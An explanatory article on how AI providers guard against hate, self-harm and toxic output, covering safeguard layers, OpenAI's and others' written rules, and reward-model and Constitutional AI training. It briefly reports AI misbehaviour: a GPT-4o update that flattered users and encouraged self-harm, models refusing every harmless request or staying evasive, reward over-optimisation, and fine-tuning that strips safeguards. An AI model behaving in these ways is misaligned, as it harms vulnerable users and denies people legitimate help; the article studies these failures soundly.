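# How AI providers train models to handle hate, self-harm and toxic content, and how application builders rely on it

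## Where safety training sits among the safeguards on an AI product

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that make them train them to be careful with certain requests, such as those for a racist joke, a way to hurt oneself, or a stream of abuse to send to a classmate. The trained model may refuse or redirect the conversation, for instance towards a crisis line. Model-level safety training builds these responses into the model itself, so they don't depend on an outside filter.

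A provider is a company that trains a model and offers it to others, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. An application builder makes a product that runs on a provider's model, such as a homework helper or a companion app. The user is the person typing into that product. Some providers also run their own apps, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.ai, where they deal with users directly.

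An application builder can use a model in two ways. The builder's software can send text to a model on the provider's computers through an API (application programming interface) and receive an answer. Alternatively, the builder can download the model if the provider has published its weights, which are the numbers that make up the model and are set by training. Anyone can run such an open-weight model on their own machines.

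Much of what protects a user of ChatGPT or Claude.ai is outside the model. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) distinguish internal safeguards, which training embeds in the model, from external ones, which monitor or filter the text around it. External safeguards, also called system-level safeguards, include crisis banners, age prediction and account closures. An application builder who relies on "the model's safety" is relying on the internal safeguards.

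### The layers between a request and an answer

The earliest safeguard a provider can apply is to remove material from the data used in pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. OpenAI uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive content in its data, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model family released in July 2026. Only the provider controls this step. It affects the model's weights, so its effects are present whether builders use the model through an API or download it.

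Filtering training data gives little lasting protection against hate and toxicity, though. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments so far and reports that removing whole scientific or engineering domains seems to build durable safeguards, while removing examples of a simpler tendency, such as toxicity, does not. A likely reason is that a model can learn to be rude from very little text but needs a great deal to learn virology.

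Post-training comes next. In these stages, a model that has already learned from bulk text learns how to behave. Most people mean this layer when they say "safety training". Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* explains that the company rewards Claude during training for appropriate answers about suicide and self-harm, and judges what is appropriate partly from people's feedback and partly from its own account of Claude's ideal character. The provider controls this training, but its effects are also stored in the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can undo it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards.

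A system prompt is a much lighter safeguard than safety training. It is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language, that a provider or application builder places before the user's conversation. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude.ai includes guidance on sensitive conversations, but it applies only in that app. A builder who uses Claude through the API writes a system prompt for their own product, which may include nothing about distress.

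Another safeguard is the moderation classifier, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as harmful so that a system can block or flag them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes how ChatGPT automatically blocks answers that classifiers identify as breaches of the safety training, with stronger protection for minors and people who have not logged in. Whoever runs the product decides whether to include a classifier. OpenAI offers a free moderation service to builders on its API, and its developer documentation page *Safety best practices* recommends using it, but the builder has to connect it and decide what happens when it raises a flag. With a downloaded model, anyone who has the files can leave the filter out.

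The last layer is account enforcement, which focuses on the person more than the text and means warning, restricting or removing users who keep breaking the rules. OpenAI extended it in ChatGPT in autumn 2026, so the app can now end a chat in which someone appears to fixate on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

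When a product uses a model through an API, the provider mostly sees the organisation paying for access, not the individual users. OpenAI therefore invites builders to attach a "safety identifier", a scrambled user ID, to each request, so that it can block one person without cutting off the whole product. OpenAI's developer page *Safety checks* lists risky biological or chemical activity as the current ground for such blocks, and does not list hate or self-harm. People can run a downloaded model without an account with the provider. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss model card* that it could not add protections to its open-weight models or revoke access to them after release.

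AI products combine several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the risks of general-purpose AI, recommends "defence-in-depth" for this reason and gives the example of a safety-trained model combined with input filters, output filters and monitoring. OpenAI has described failures in two of ChatGPT's own layers. The trained behaviour can weaken in a long conversation, so a model that pointed to a hotline at the first mention of suicide might give an answer that breaks the rules many messages later. The classifier sometimes underestimates how severe a message is and lets it pass. When both are running, one may catch what the other misses, but a product with only the trained layer has no second layer to catch the model's mistakes.

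### One message, three routes

Suppose someone writes, "I've been giving my things away. It'll be easier for everyone soon." They hint at suicide without mentioning a method or asking for anything.

On Claude.ai, the model reads a message that hints at self-harm after Anthropic's system prompt and answers as it was trained to, ideally with care and a suggestion to seek human help. Meanwhile, a classifier scans the conversation, and if it detects a possible risk, the app shows a banner with helplines for the user's country and a link to a safety-plan tool. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* tells users that the banner comes from a detection system separate from Claude. The banner can therefore appear even when the model has missed the hint.

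Adults who use ChatGPT can name a friend or relative in advance as a "trusted contact", as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, the app tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained reviewers then look at the situation, and OpenAI tries to finish the review within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short notice that includes none of the chat. Parents who have linked a teenager's account can also receive alerts. Both features have to be set up beforehand, and they depend on OpenAI running the app and knowing whose account it is.

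If a user sends the same message to a third-party study app that uses one of these models through an API, the trained behaviour is still there, and the model may well respond kindly and mention a helpline. The banner doesn't appear, because Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm places the automated detection in its consumer-facing application. If the study app's system prompt limits the model to algebra, that instruction precedes the conversation in place of Anthropic's guidance on distress. Whether anything besides the model picks up the message depends on the safeguards the builder has added.

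When someone downloads a model, the provider supplies only the weights. An unmodified copy may answer much as it would through an API, but fine-tuning may change its answers, and users have little means of telling whether someone has fine-tuned the copy they are using.

| Layer | Provider's own app | Third-party app through the API | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of pretraining data | Present | Present | Present |
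| Post-training | Present | Present | Present, unless someone has trained it away |
| System prompt | Written by the provider | Written by the application builder | Written by whoever runs the model, if anyone |
| Classifier for self-harm | Run by the provider; can bring up a crisis banner | Only if the builder adds one | Only if whoever runs the model adds one |
| Human review or alerts | In ChatGPT, for some users | Only if the builder sets them up | None from the provider |
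| Account enforcement | By the provider | By the builder; the provider can also cut off the builder | None from the provider |

The routes also differ in whether the provider can withdraw a faulty model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and outside evaluation found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model. It had over three million downloads a month from a single site, and nobody can recall those copies.

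OpenAI tests its models for disallowed content without system-level safeguards, and Anthropic runs its self-harm tests without the Claude.ai system prompt. Their published results therefore roughly reflect what an application builder receives, and leave out much of the protection that users of the providers' own apps have.

### From toxic wording to the person in the conversation

Early language models had almost none of these layers. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how toxic their output was. The researchers cut 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and had five models, including OpenAI's GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, each write 25 short continuations of every first half. They scored the continuations with Google's Perspective API, a commercial tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to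 drive people out of a discussion. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

When GPT-3 continued each opening 25 times, it produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic openings and, more surprisingly, for half of the harmless ones. Failing a model for one toxic result in 25 is a strict standard, but a product with many users generates far more than 25 answers.

GPT-2's toxic output may come from its training data, where about 4% of documents scored as toxic even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive forums. The remedies available at the time only partly worked. Blocking GPT-2 from using a list of swearwords and slurs reduced the share of harmless openings that led to a toxic result only from 48% to 43%. Further training on non-toxic text was much more effective, reducing the share to 23%.

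The prompts and the scoring tool soon became standard. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on another large model, followed two earlier studies in using both, and warned that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for applications. But Gehman and colleagues pointed out that detectors of this kind overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", and of text in African American English. A provider that filtered its training data by these scores could remove Black authors' writing along with the abuse.

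For years, research focused mainly on harmful wording. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 372 studies of language models and harmful content in *Guardians and Offenders* and found that most dealt with slurs, stereotypes and profanity, which are easier to label and build tests from. Harassment, where the harm depends on who is saying what to whom, received less attention.

By 2025 providers were putting more emphasis on mental health, as people brought their private troubles to chatbots. In August of that year the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued OpenAI, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported. Two months later OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal intent, as reported in The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health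 conversations* (2025). The same month, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for mental health and for emotional reliance on the chatbot. A toxicity score is no use for either, because a warm, polite answer can still harm a desperate person. By May 2026 the company was working on danger that builds up gradually over a conversation, as described in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

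### Why hate, self-harm and toxicity are different problems

Users who ask for hateful content mostly want to use it on somebody else. The person at risk is usually outside the conversation, so a refusal doesn't harm them and may protect them. But historians and content moderators need to handle the same material. Chu and colleagues gave nine models harmful texts of ten kinds, including hate, with innocent-looking tasks. When the task was translation, just over half of the texts on average led to a harmful output. The researchers treat this as a failure, reasoning that a conscientious human translator would stop. However, a refusal would fail a moderator trying to find out what a foreign-language post says. The text is the same in both cases, and the model seldom has information about who is asking.

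With self-harm, the person at risk is usually the one typing. Even when the model should refuse a request, a bare refusal can be a bad answer because it leaves that person alone at a dangerous moment. The model has to withhold the method and keep talking to them. It also has to notice people who ask for nothing, like the writer in the example above. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it might refer imminent threats against other people to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for the user's privacy.

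Toxicity is a matter of tone, and tone depends on the setting. A swearword may be friendly between teammates or necessary in a novel, but wrong in a reply from a bank. Abuse can also contain no swearwords. Zhang and colleagues distinguish explicit toxicity from implicit toxicity, which uses sarcasm, euphemism or metaphor and relies on the reader's knowledge of the world. A provider training one model for thousands of products cannot know which setting it will be used in, but the application builder does and can describe it in the system prompt.

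## What providers' written rules say about hate, self-harm and toxicity

Because providers don't know the setting in which a model will be used, they fix some rules for every product and let builders or users change the rest. The large companies publish at least part of these rules, in two kinds of document. A behaviour document describes how the model should respond, and the provider trains the model towards it. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic's is the constitution it wrote for Claude. A usage policy states what customers may not do with the service, and the provider enforces it against their accounts.

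A company needs rules for its customers as well as for its model, because the model has only the text it is given. A mildly unpleasant message becomes harassment when somebody sends it 400 times a day, but the model that drafted it may have received only one request. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) bar customers from using its services for threats, intimidation or harassment, for promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and for violence, "including hate-based violence". The Model Spec also covers hateful text that leads to no violence or harassment.

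### How OpenAI ranks its rules

OpenAI's Model Spec of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) gives every rule one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override a root rule, whether through a system prompt or a user's request. Only OpenAI can change a system rule, for instance to suit a user's age. Below these are developer rules, which an application builder can override, and user rules, which either the builder or the user can override by asking explicitly. Guidelines are the lowest level, and context alone can override them. For example, if a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the guideline against swearing no longer applies, even if the user doesn't mention swearing.

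OpenAI introduced the separate root level in September 2025. Before then, it gave its unchangeable rules and its adjustable system messages the same rank, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that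 the chain of command was fundamentally unchanged and that the document as a whole was "philosophically and practically similar". The 2025 wording on hate and self-harm is therefore still a good guide to what OpenAI wants, though OpenAI made many small edits and exact phrases may have changed.

### Hate depends on the target

One of OpenAI's root rules forbids hateful content that targets protected groups, such as those defined by race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. The rule covers slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanises. Another root rule forbids praising or aiding extremist movements that promote violence.

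Two of OpenAI's worked examples treat excluding people by race differently from excluding parents. If a user asks for a classified ad for a roommate in Brooklyn that says "No white people", the model should write the ad but leave out the exclusion. Another user asks for the same ad with "No parents" instead. The model should write that ad exactly as requested, and refusing would break the rules.

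OpenAI's rule protects people but allows criticism of beliefs and practices. If a user asks for a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is outdated and harmful, OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation. This matters for counter-speech (text that argues against hate) because it often contains the same words as the hate.

### What became of toxicity

The older research described earlier scored text for rudeness, whoever it was aimed at. OpenAI has no single rule for this and instead covers it in the root rule on hate, a user-level rule on abuse and a guideline on profanity. A builder who asks whether the model "blocks toxic content" is therefore asking about three rules of very different strength.

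Under the abuse rule, the model should avoid gratuitous abuse, harassment or negativity towards individuals, "unless explicitly instructed to do so" in a context that breaks no other rule. In OpenAI's example, a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast, and the model should joke about both the professor's height and hair. If the professor asked for jokes about a disability, the root rule on hate would apply.

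The restriction on profanity is weaker still. Under the 2025 edition of OpenAI's rules, the model should swear only in clearly appropriate contexts, but it should not refuse a user who requests rap lyrics about cats with an obscenity in every line. Perspective, the scoring tool Gehman and colleagues used, would probably rate those lyrics as highly toxic.

The guideline on profanity was part of the Model Spec's style advice, and OpenAI retired most of the detailed style advice in October 2026. Style should now adapt to people's preferences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI has been moving in this direction since early 2025, when it added "intellectual freedom" to the document, the idea that people should be able to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. In most cases, users can now get profanity, insults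 and crude humour by asking for them.

The abuse rule has a gap because, read literally, it lets a user request cruel remarks about a classmate's haircut, which is not a protected characteristic. OpenAI's example of a user who taunts a gay schoolmate doesn't resolve this, because those taunts concern sexual orientation, though the model's recommended answer does offer jokes that put nobody down. The usage policy forbids harassment of any kind, but it applies to accounts, after the model has already written the remarks.

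### Self-harm rules require an answer

The root rule on self-harm forbids the model from encouraging or enabling it. The rule also requires the model to convey to the person that they are not alone and that people and resources can help, and to urge them to seek immediate help if the danger is imminent.

The rule also covers people who never mention suicide. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. Answering with the name of a hardware store violates the rule. The same question would be harmless from someone hanging a swing, so the model must judge from the surrounding details.

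A second, user-level rule covers how to talk about mental health in general. The model should acknowledge feelings, avoid diagnoses and empty reassurance, and never change the subject or quit the conversation. OpenAI marks several safe-looking replies to a suicidal user as violations. In one, the model says it isn't a therapist and then gives a helpline number, so a test that only checks for a helpline would pass it.

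According to its release notes, OpenAI extended the self-harm section in October 2025 to cover delusions and mania, and added a root-level section against language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model. In December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, with whom the model should take extra care over self-harm, body image and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

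### When hateful words may appear

OpenAI allows the model to refer to or depict hateful content for critical, analytical or educational purposes, if it doesn't endorse or legitimise that content. When a user asks for an example of propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", the model may quote an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s if it labels the line as extremist propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people. An answer violates the rule if it gives the same quotation with only the date and a remark that the slogan was common at the time, because it doesn't criticise the slogan.

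The rules are less clear about hate in fiction. The rule on erotica and extreme gore makes an explicit exception for artistic contexts. The rule on hate mentions only critical, analytical and educational contexts, so a novelist has to rely on the word "depictions".

Translation and content labelling come under a separate root rule, often called the transformation exception. The model should comply with limited requests to translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify or correct text the user has supplied, even if the result would ordinarily not be allowed. It may use only what the user pasted in, and may not add hateful material or fetch the text from a link.

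OpenAI argues that a person who already has the text gains little from a translation, which other tools could produce anyway, and that content moderators need this kind of help. This is a good argument for helping moderators but a weaker one for helping propagandists, because an English version of a hateful Polish leaflet can reach a new audience, and a grammatical leaflet works better than a clumsy one. OpenAI responds that the model often can't tell moderators from propagandists, so the company may use systems outside the model to block requests or watch for unusual activity.

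OpenAI's standard conflicts with that of Chu and colleagues, who counted such translations as failures. By OpenAI's standard, many of the translations were correct and some of the refusals were errors. Readers need to choose between the two standards before they can interpret a failure rate on this task.

### One slur, five requests

Suppose a social media post uses a slur to tell an ethnic group to leave town. Five requests about that post would get different answers under the 2025 Model Spec.

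1. A user wants five more posts like it for a local forum. The model should refuse, since this is new hateful content. It can offer to help with any underlying complaint about the town in terms that attack nobody.
2. A moderator pastes in the post and asks whether it is hate speech. The model should label it. If the post also contains an order to the model, such as a demand to mark it as harmless, the model should ignore that, because quoted text has no authority.
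3. A user who doesn't read the language pastes in the post and asks what it means. The model should translate it, slur included.
4. A teacher asks for help explaining to a class how the post works on its readers. The model may quote it, clearly marked and with criticism.
5. A novelist wants a new scene in which a bigoted landlord speaks the line. The rules support a depiction that doesn't endorse the landlord, but no example settles how much abuse the scene may contain.

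The first and last requests can be identical, since anyone who wants new abusive text can claim to be writing a novel. The landlord case is a hard one, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in 2026 have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

Builders of moderation tools face a stricter limit. The model may label 500 existing hateful posts but should not write 500 new ones, even to train a classifier to detect such posts, because the transformation exception does not cover new hateful content made for a good purpose.

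### How other companies divide the same ground

Anthropic relies less on separate rules. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's "rules of action" with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 has a short list of absolute prohibitions, which covers things like weapons of mass destruction and sexual material involving children, but not hate or self-harm. For most other requests, Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that works best across all of them. Most people who paste in a slur to ask what it means just want to know, so this method usually gives the same answer as OpenAI's rules. This method is harder to check from outside because there is often no written answer to compare with the model's.

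Anthropic's Usage Policy of September 2025 is more specific and forbids inciting hateful behaviour, promoting or glamorising suicide and self-harm, and bullying or humiliating people. Swearing alone does not violate it, and the constitution lets users ask Claude for crude language or harsh feedback.

Google's policy guidelines for the Gemini app put hate, bullying and threats under one heading, and classify instructions for suicide or self-harm under dangerous activities. They allow exceptions for educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses, so they accommodate fiction more clearly than OpenAI's rule does. Google's API has used different terms. In 2025 its developer documentation defined the "hate speech" filter as covering rude, disrespectful or profane content, so a builder who relaxed that filter to allow swearing also relaxed the protection against hate.

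Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, a family of open-weight models from 2025, forbids harassment, bullying and the promotion of self-harm, including eating disorders. The policy is a contract with whoever downloads the model and contains little about how Meta wants the model to answer. What Meta forbids users to do can differ a good deal from what it allows a model to write. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta rulebook that let the company's own chatbots write statements demeaning people for their protected characteristics. Meta confirmed the document was genuine.

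xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, published a much shorter acceptable use policy in January 2025. It forbids promoting serious harm to human life, the user's own included, and has no heading for hate. Some of xAI's working rules were in Grok's system prompt, which for a time told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI removed that line in July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic messages on X.

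An outside list helps in comparing these documents. In December 2024, MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that builds benchmarks, released a safety test called AILuminate with twelve categories of hazard. One covers hate and another covers suicide and self-harm, while the rest include violent crimes, defamation, privacy and sexual content. No category covers toxicity, profanity or rudeness, so a model could swear throughout the test and still get a good grade.

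| Document | Hate | Self-harm | Insults and profanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025 wording | Fixed ban on hateful content about protected groups | Fixed ban, plus a duty to offer support | Allowed on request, within the other rules |
| Anthropic's constitution and Usage Policy | Policy bans incitement of hateful behaviour | Policy bans promoting or glamorising it | Bullying banned; crude language on request |
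| Google's Gemini app guidelines | Under one heading with bullying and threats | Instructions banned as a dangerous activity | Bullying banned; no heading for profanity |
| Meta's Llama 4 policy | No separate heading; bans abuse of groups | Promotion banned, including eating disorders | Bullying banned; no heading for profanity |
| xAI's policy of January 2025 | No separate heading | Under serious harm to human life | No separate heading |
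| AILuminate | Separate category | Separate category | No category |

OpenAI has also changed its own categories over time. Its safety tests used to separate self-harm intent, where a person expresses a wish to hurt themselves, from self-harm instructions, where a person asks for a method. Later reports gave a single score called "self-harm (standard)". In 2026 OpenAI merged harassment into hate, but it tests mental health and emotional reliance separately.

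These changes make scores from different years hard to compare. The merger with hate also means builders can't tell from a single score whether a model handles hate or abuse of individuals badly. The difference matters to them because hate towards a protected group breaks a root rule, while abuse of an individual may break only a default.

### What an application builder can change

OpenAI gives builders broad latitude, reasoning that those who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors. A builder can forbid swearing, refuse all discussion of extremism or limit the model to algebra. Builders can loosen only rules below the root and system levels.

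| OpenAI rule, 2025 edition | Level | Who can loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| No hateful content about protected groups | Root | Nobody |
| No encouraging or enabling self-harm | Root | Nobody |
| No language that isolates people or fosters emotional reliance | Root | Nobody |
| No erotica or extreme gore outside suitable contexts | System | OpenAI |
| No gratuitous abuse of individuals | User | Builder or user, explicitly |
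| Supportive manner in conversations about mental health | User | Builder or user, explicitly |
| Professional tone and little profanity | Guideline | Builder, user or context |

So a comedy app can have the model insult its users, but not for their religion. A study app limited to algebra can keep the model from chatting about a student's bad week. If the student hints at suicide, though, the root rule overrides the algebra instruction, and the model should respond to the danger.

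Anthropic has a similar minimum requirement. Operators, its word for application builders, can limit what Claude discusses, but Claude should still point users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. Users who just want to vent can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, provided their messages show no signs of danger.

OpenAI holds its own products to a higher standard than it requires of builders. It promises that customisation in ChatGPT will never override any principle above the guideline level, which protects the model's supportive manner in conversations about mental health. It encourages API customers to do the same but doesn't require it. A companion app could therefore tell the model to be brisk with sad users without breaking OpenAI's usage policies, and its users would lack a protection that ChatGPT's users have.

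These rules describe how the companies want their models to behave. According to Constantin, OpenAI acknowledged again in October 2026 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. So although no builder has permission to change a root rule, the models may not always follow it.

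## How a model is trained to refuse

A provider's written rules have no effect on a model until training changes its weights. Suppose a user pastes in the post from the previous section, which uses a slur to tell an ethnic group to leave town, and asks for five more like it for a local forum. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should refuse.

A model that has only been pretrained probably wouldn't refuse a request for hateful posts. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and the most likely text after a hateful post and a request for more is more hateful posts. Post-training has to make a refusal more likely than those posts, while keeping the model willing to help a moderator who pastes in a slur from the same post and asks whether it is hate speech.

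### Learning from example answers

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write or select good answers to a set of requests, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability it gives each token of those answers. For the forum request, a good answer might be a short refusal with an offer to help write about the town's problems. The set also needs requests that the model should comply with, or the model may learn to refuse any request that contains a slur.

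This stage trains the model only on good answers. The model learns to imitate a refusal, but the examples don't show that writing five hateful posts is far worse than wording a refusal clumsily.

### Learning from comparisons

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons between answers for training. Crowdworkers tried to bait a model into harmful answers and chose between two possible replies at each turn. In separate conversations, workers compared replies only for helpfulness.

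Trainers use these choices to build a reward model, a second network that reads a request and an answer and gives the answer a score. The usual method comes from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. Training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity, the Bradley–Terry loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

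Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ is the answer the worker preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The reward model's score for answer $y$ to request $x$ is $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ are the model's adjustable weights. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all comparisons.

Suppose the reward model scores the refusal 1.5 and the five hateful posts −0.5. The gap of 2 means the model predicts an 88% chance that a worker would prefer the refusal. If the worker did prefer it, the loss is 0.13. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 2.13, and training would change the weights much more.

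The reward model learns which of two answers people prefer. Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and no fixed score separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

The mix of comparisons matters too. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a dataset with more comparisons about helpfulness than about harm. When the researchers gave the harm comparisons ten times more weight, errors on helpfulness rose by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Larger models seem better able to learn helpfulness and harmlessness together.

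### Reinforcement learning

In the next stage, the model writes its own answers to a large set of requests, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The standard objective is:

$$\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

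The first half is the average reward. Here $D$ is the collection of training requests, $\theta$ stands for the weights of the model being trained, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that this model gives answer $y$ to request $x$. The reward model $r_\phi$ stays fixed.

The second half penalizes the model for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it was when this stage began. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from that copy's, and is zero if they are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

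The penalty for a single answer is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become since the start. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a refusal that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.3 points, which is a small deduction if the reward model scores it two points above the hateful posts.

Trainers add the penalty because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model trained against it for too long learns to produce whatever the reward model scores too highly. Bai and colleagues saw this in their own models. When a user asked one of them whether white people are superior to other races, it firmly rejected the idea but added, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

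### Problems with human labels

A model trained on human comparisons of replies learns the preferences of the people who made them. Anthropic's early crowdworkers preferred evasive replies when a request was harmful, so its models learned to say that they couldn't answer. After one objectionable message, a model could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes similar problems at OpenAI. Some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help someone in another country. More seriously, the first model trained on the annotators' comparisons refused every harmless request in the test set.

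The cause was that only a third of the harmless requests in the data came with a refusal marked as a bad answer. The reward model therefore scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety comparisons made up just 1% of the reward model's data, but they were enough to spoil the whole model. The researchers had to add examples of bad refusals by hand and train again.

Labels also go out of date when a provider changes its rules. Providers have therefore moved much of the labelling to models, which apply rules that people write.

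### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's method, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts with a model trained only to be helpful, a short list of written principles and 182,831 prompts likely to draw out harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts and a model wrote the rest.

Given the forum request, the helpful-only model would probably write the five posts. The trainers then ask the model to critique its answer by identifying anything harmful, racist or toxic, and then to rewrite the answer without those things. They repeat this four times, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random. Finally, they discard the critiques and fine-tune a pretrained model on the original requests and the revised answers.

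This fine-tuned model then writes two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, one randomly chosen principle and the two answers, labelled A and B. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The feedback model's probabilities for A and B become the label, so the label reflects how strongly the model favors one answer. Anthropic combined these labels with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on both sets and ran reinforcement learning as before.

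Only the feedback model receives the principles, so the model in training has to learn the rules from requests, revised answers and scores alone.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels about harm, and it was almost never evasive. But the comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because Anthropic had told these workers to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, whereas the older model had learned from workers who rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement may come from the better instructions, and would also have appeared with human labels collected under them.

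The individual parts of the method also mattered less than one might expect. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewritten answers were still better than the originals, and large models did nearly as well without the critique step. Using more principles made the rewritten answers more varied but did not make them less harmful.

### Rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues objected that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the definition of harm to the model. They start instead with a detailed policy. Under their example policy, the model refuses requests for hateful content with a brief apology, fully answers requests to classify or summarise such content, and responds with empathy to people who express a wish to hurt themselves, without giving any method.

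The researchers broke the policy into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgemental language". A grader model takes the request, one answer, a description of the policy and one proposition, and outputs the probability that the proposition is true. The team used 6,700 safety-related conversations for training, but needed only 518 hand-labelled answers to tune the grader's instructions.

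The reward is a simple sum:

$$R_{\mathrm{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\mathrm{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

$R_{\mathrm{rm}}$ is an ordinary helpfulness reward model's score for answer $c$ to request $p$. Each $\phi_i$ is a number from the grader, usually the probability that proposition $i$ is true (this $\phi$ is unrelated to the weights in the earlier formula). Each $w_i$ sets how much that proposition adds or subtracts.

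The example below applies this to the forum request, using invented scores and weights. For simplicity, the grader rates every proposition as certainly true (1) or certainly false (0).

| Candidate answer | Helpfulness reward | Contains hateful content (−2) | Refuses (+1) | Judgemental (−1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the five posts | 2.4 | Yes | No | No | 0.4 |
| Refuses and calls the user a disgrace | 1.1 | No | Yes | Yes | 1.1 |
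| Apologises briefly and refuses | 0.6 | No | Yes | No | 1.6 |

The five posts score highest on helpfulness alone, and the polite refusal scores lowest. Adding the rules reverses that order. But if all three weights were half as large, the posts would score 1.4 and both refusals 1.1, so training would reward hate despite the rule against it.

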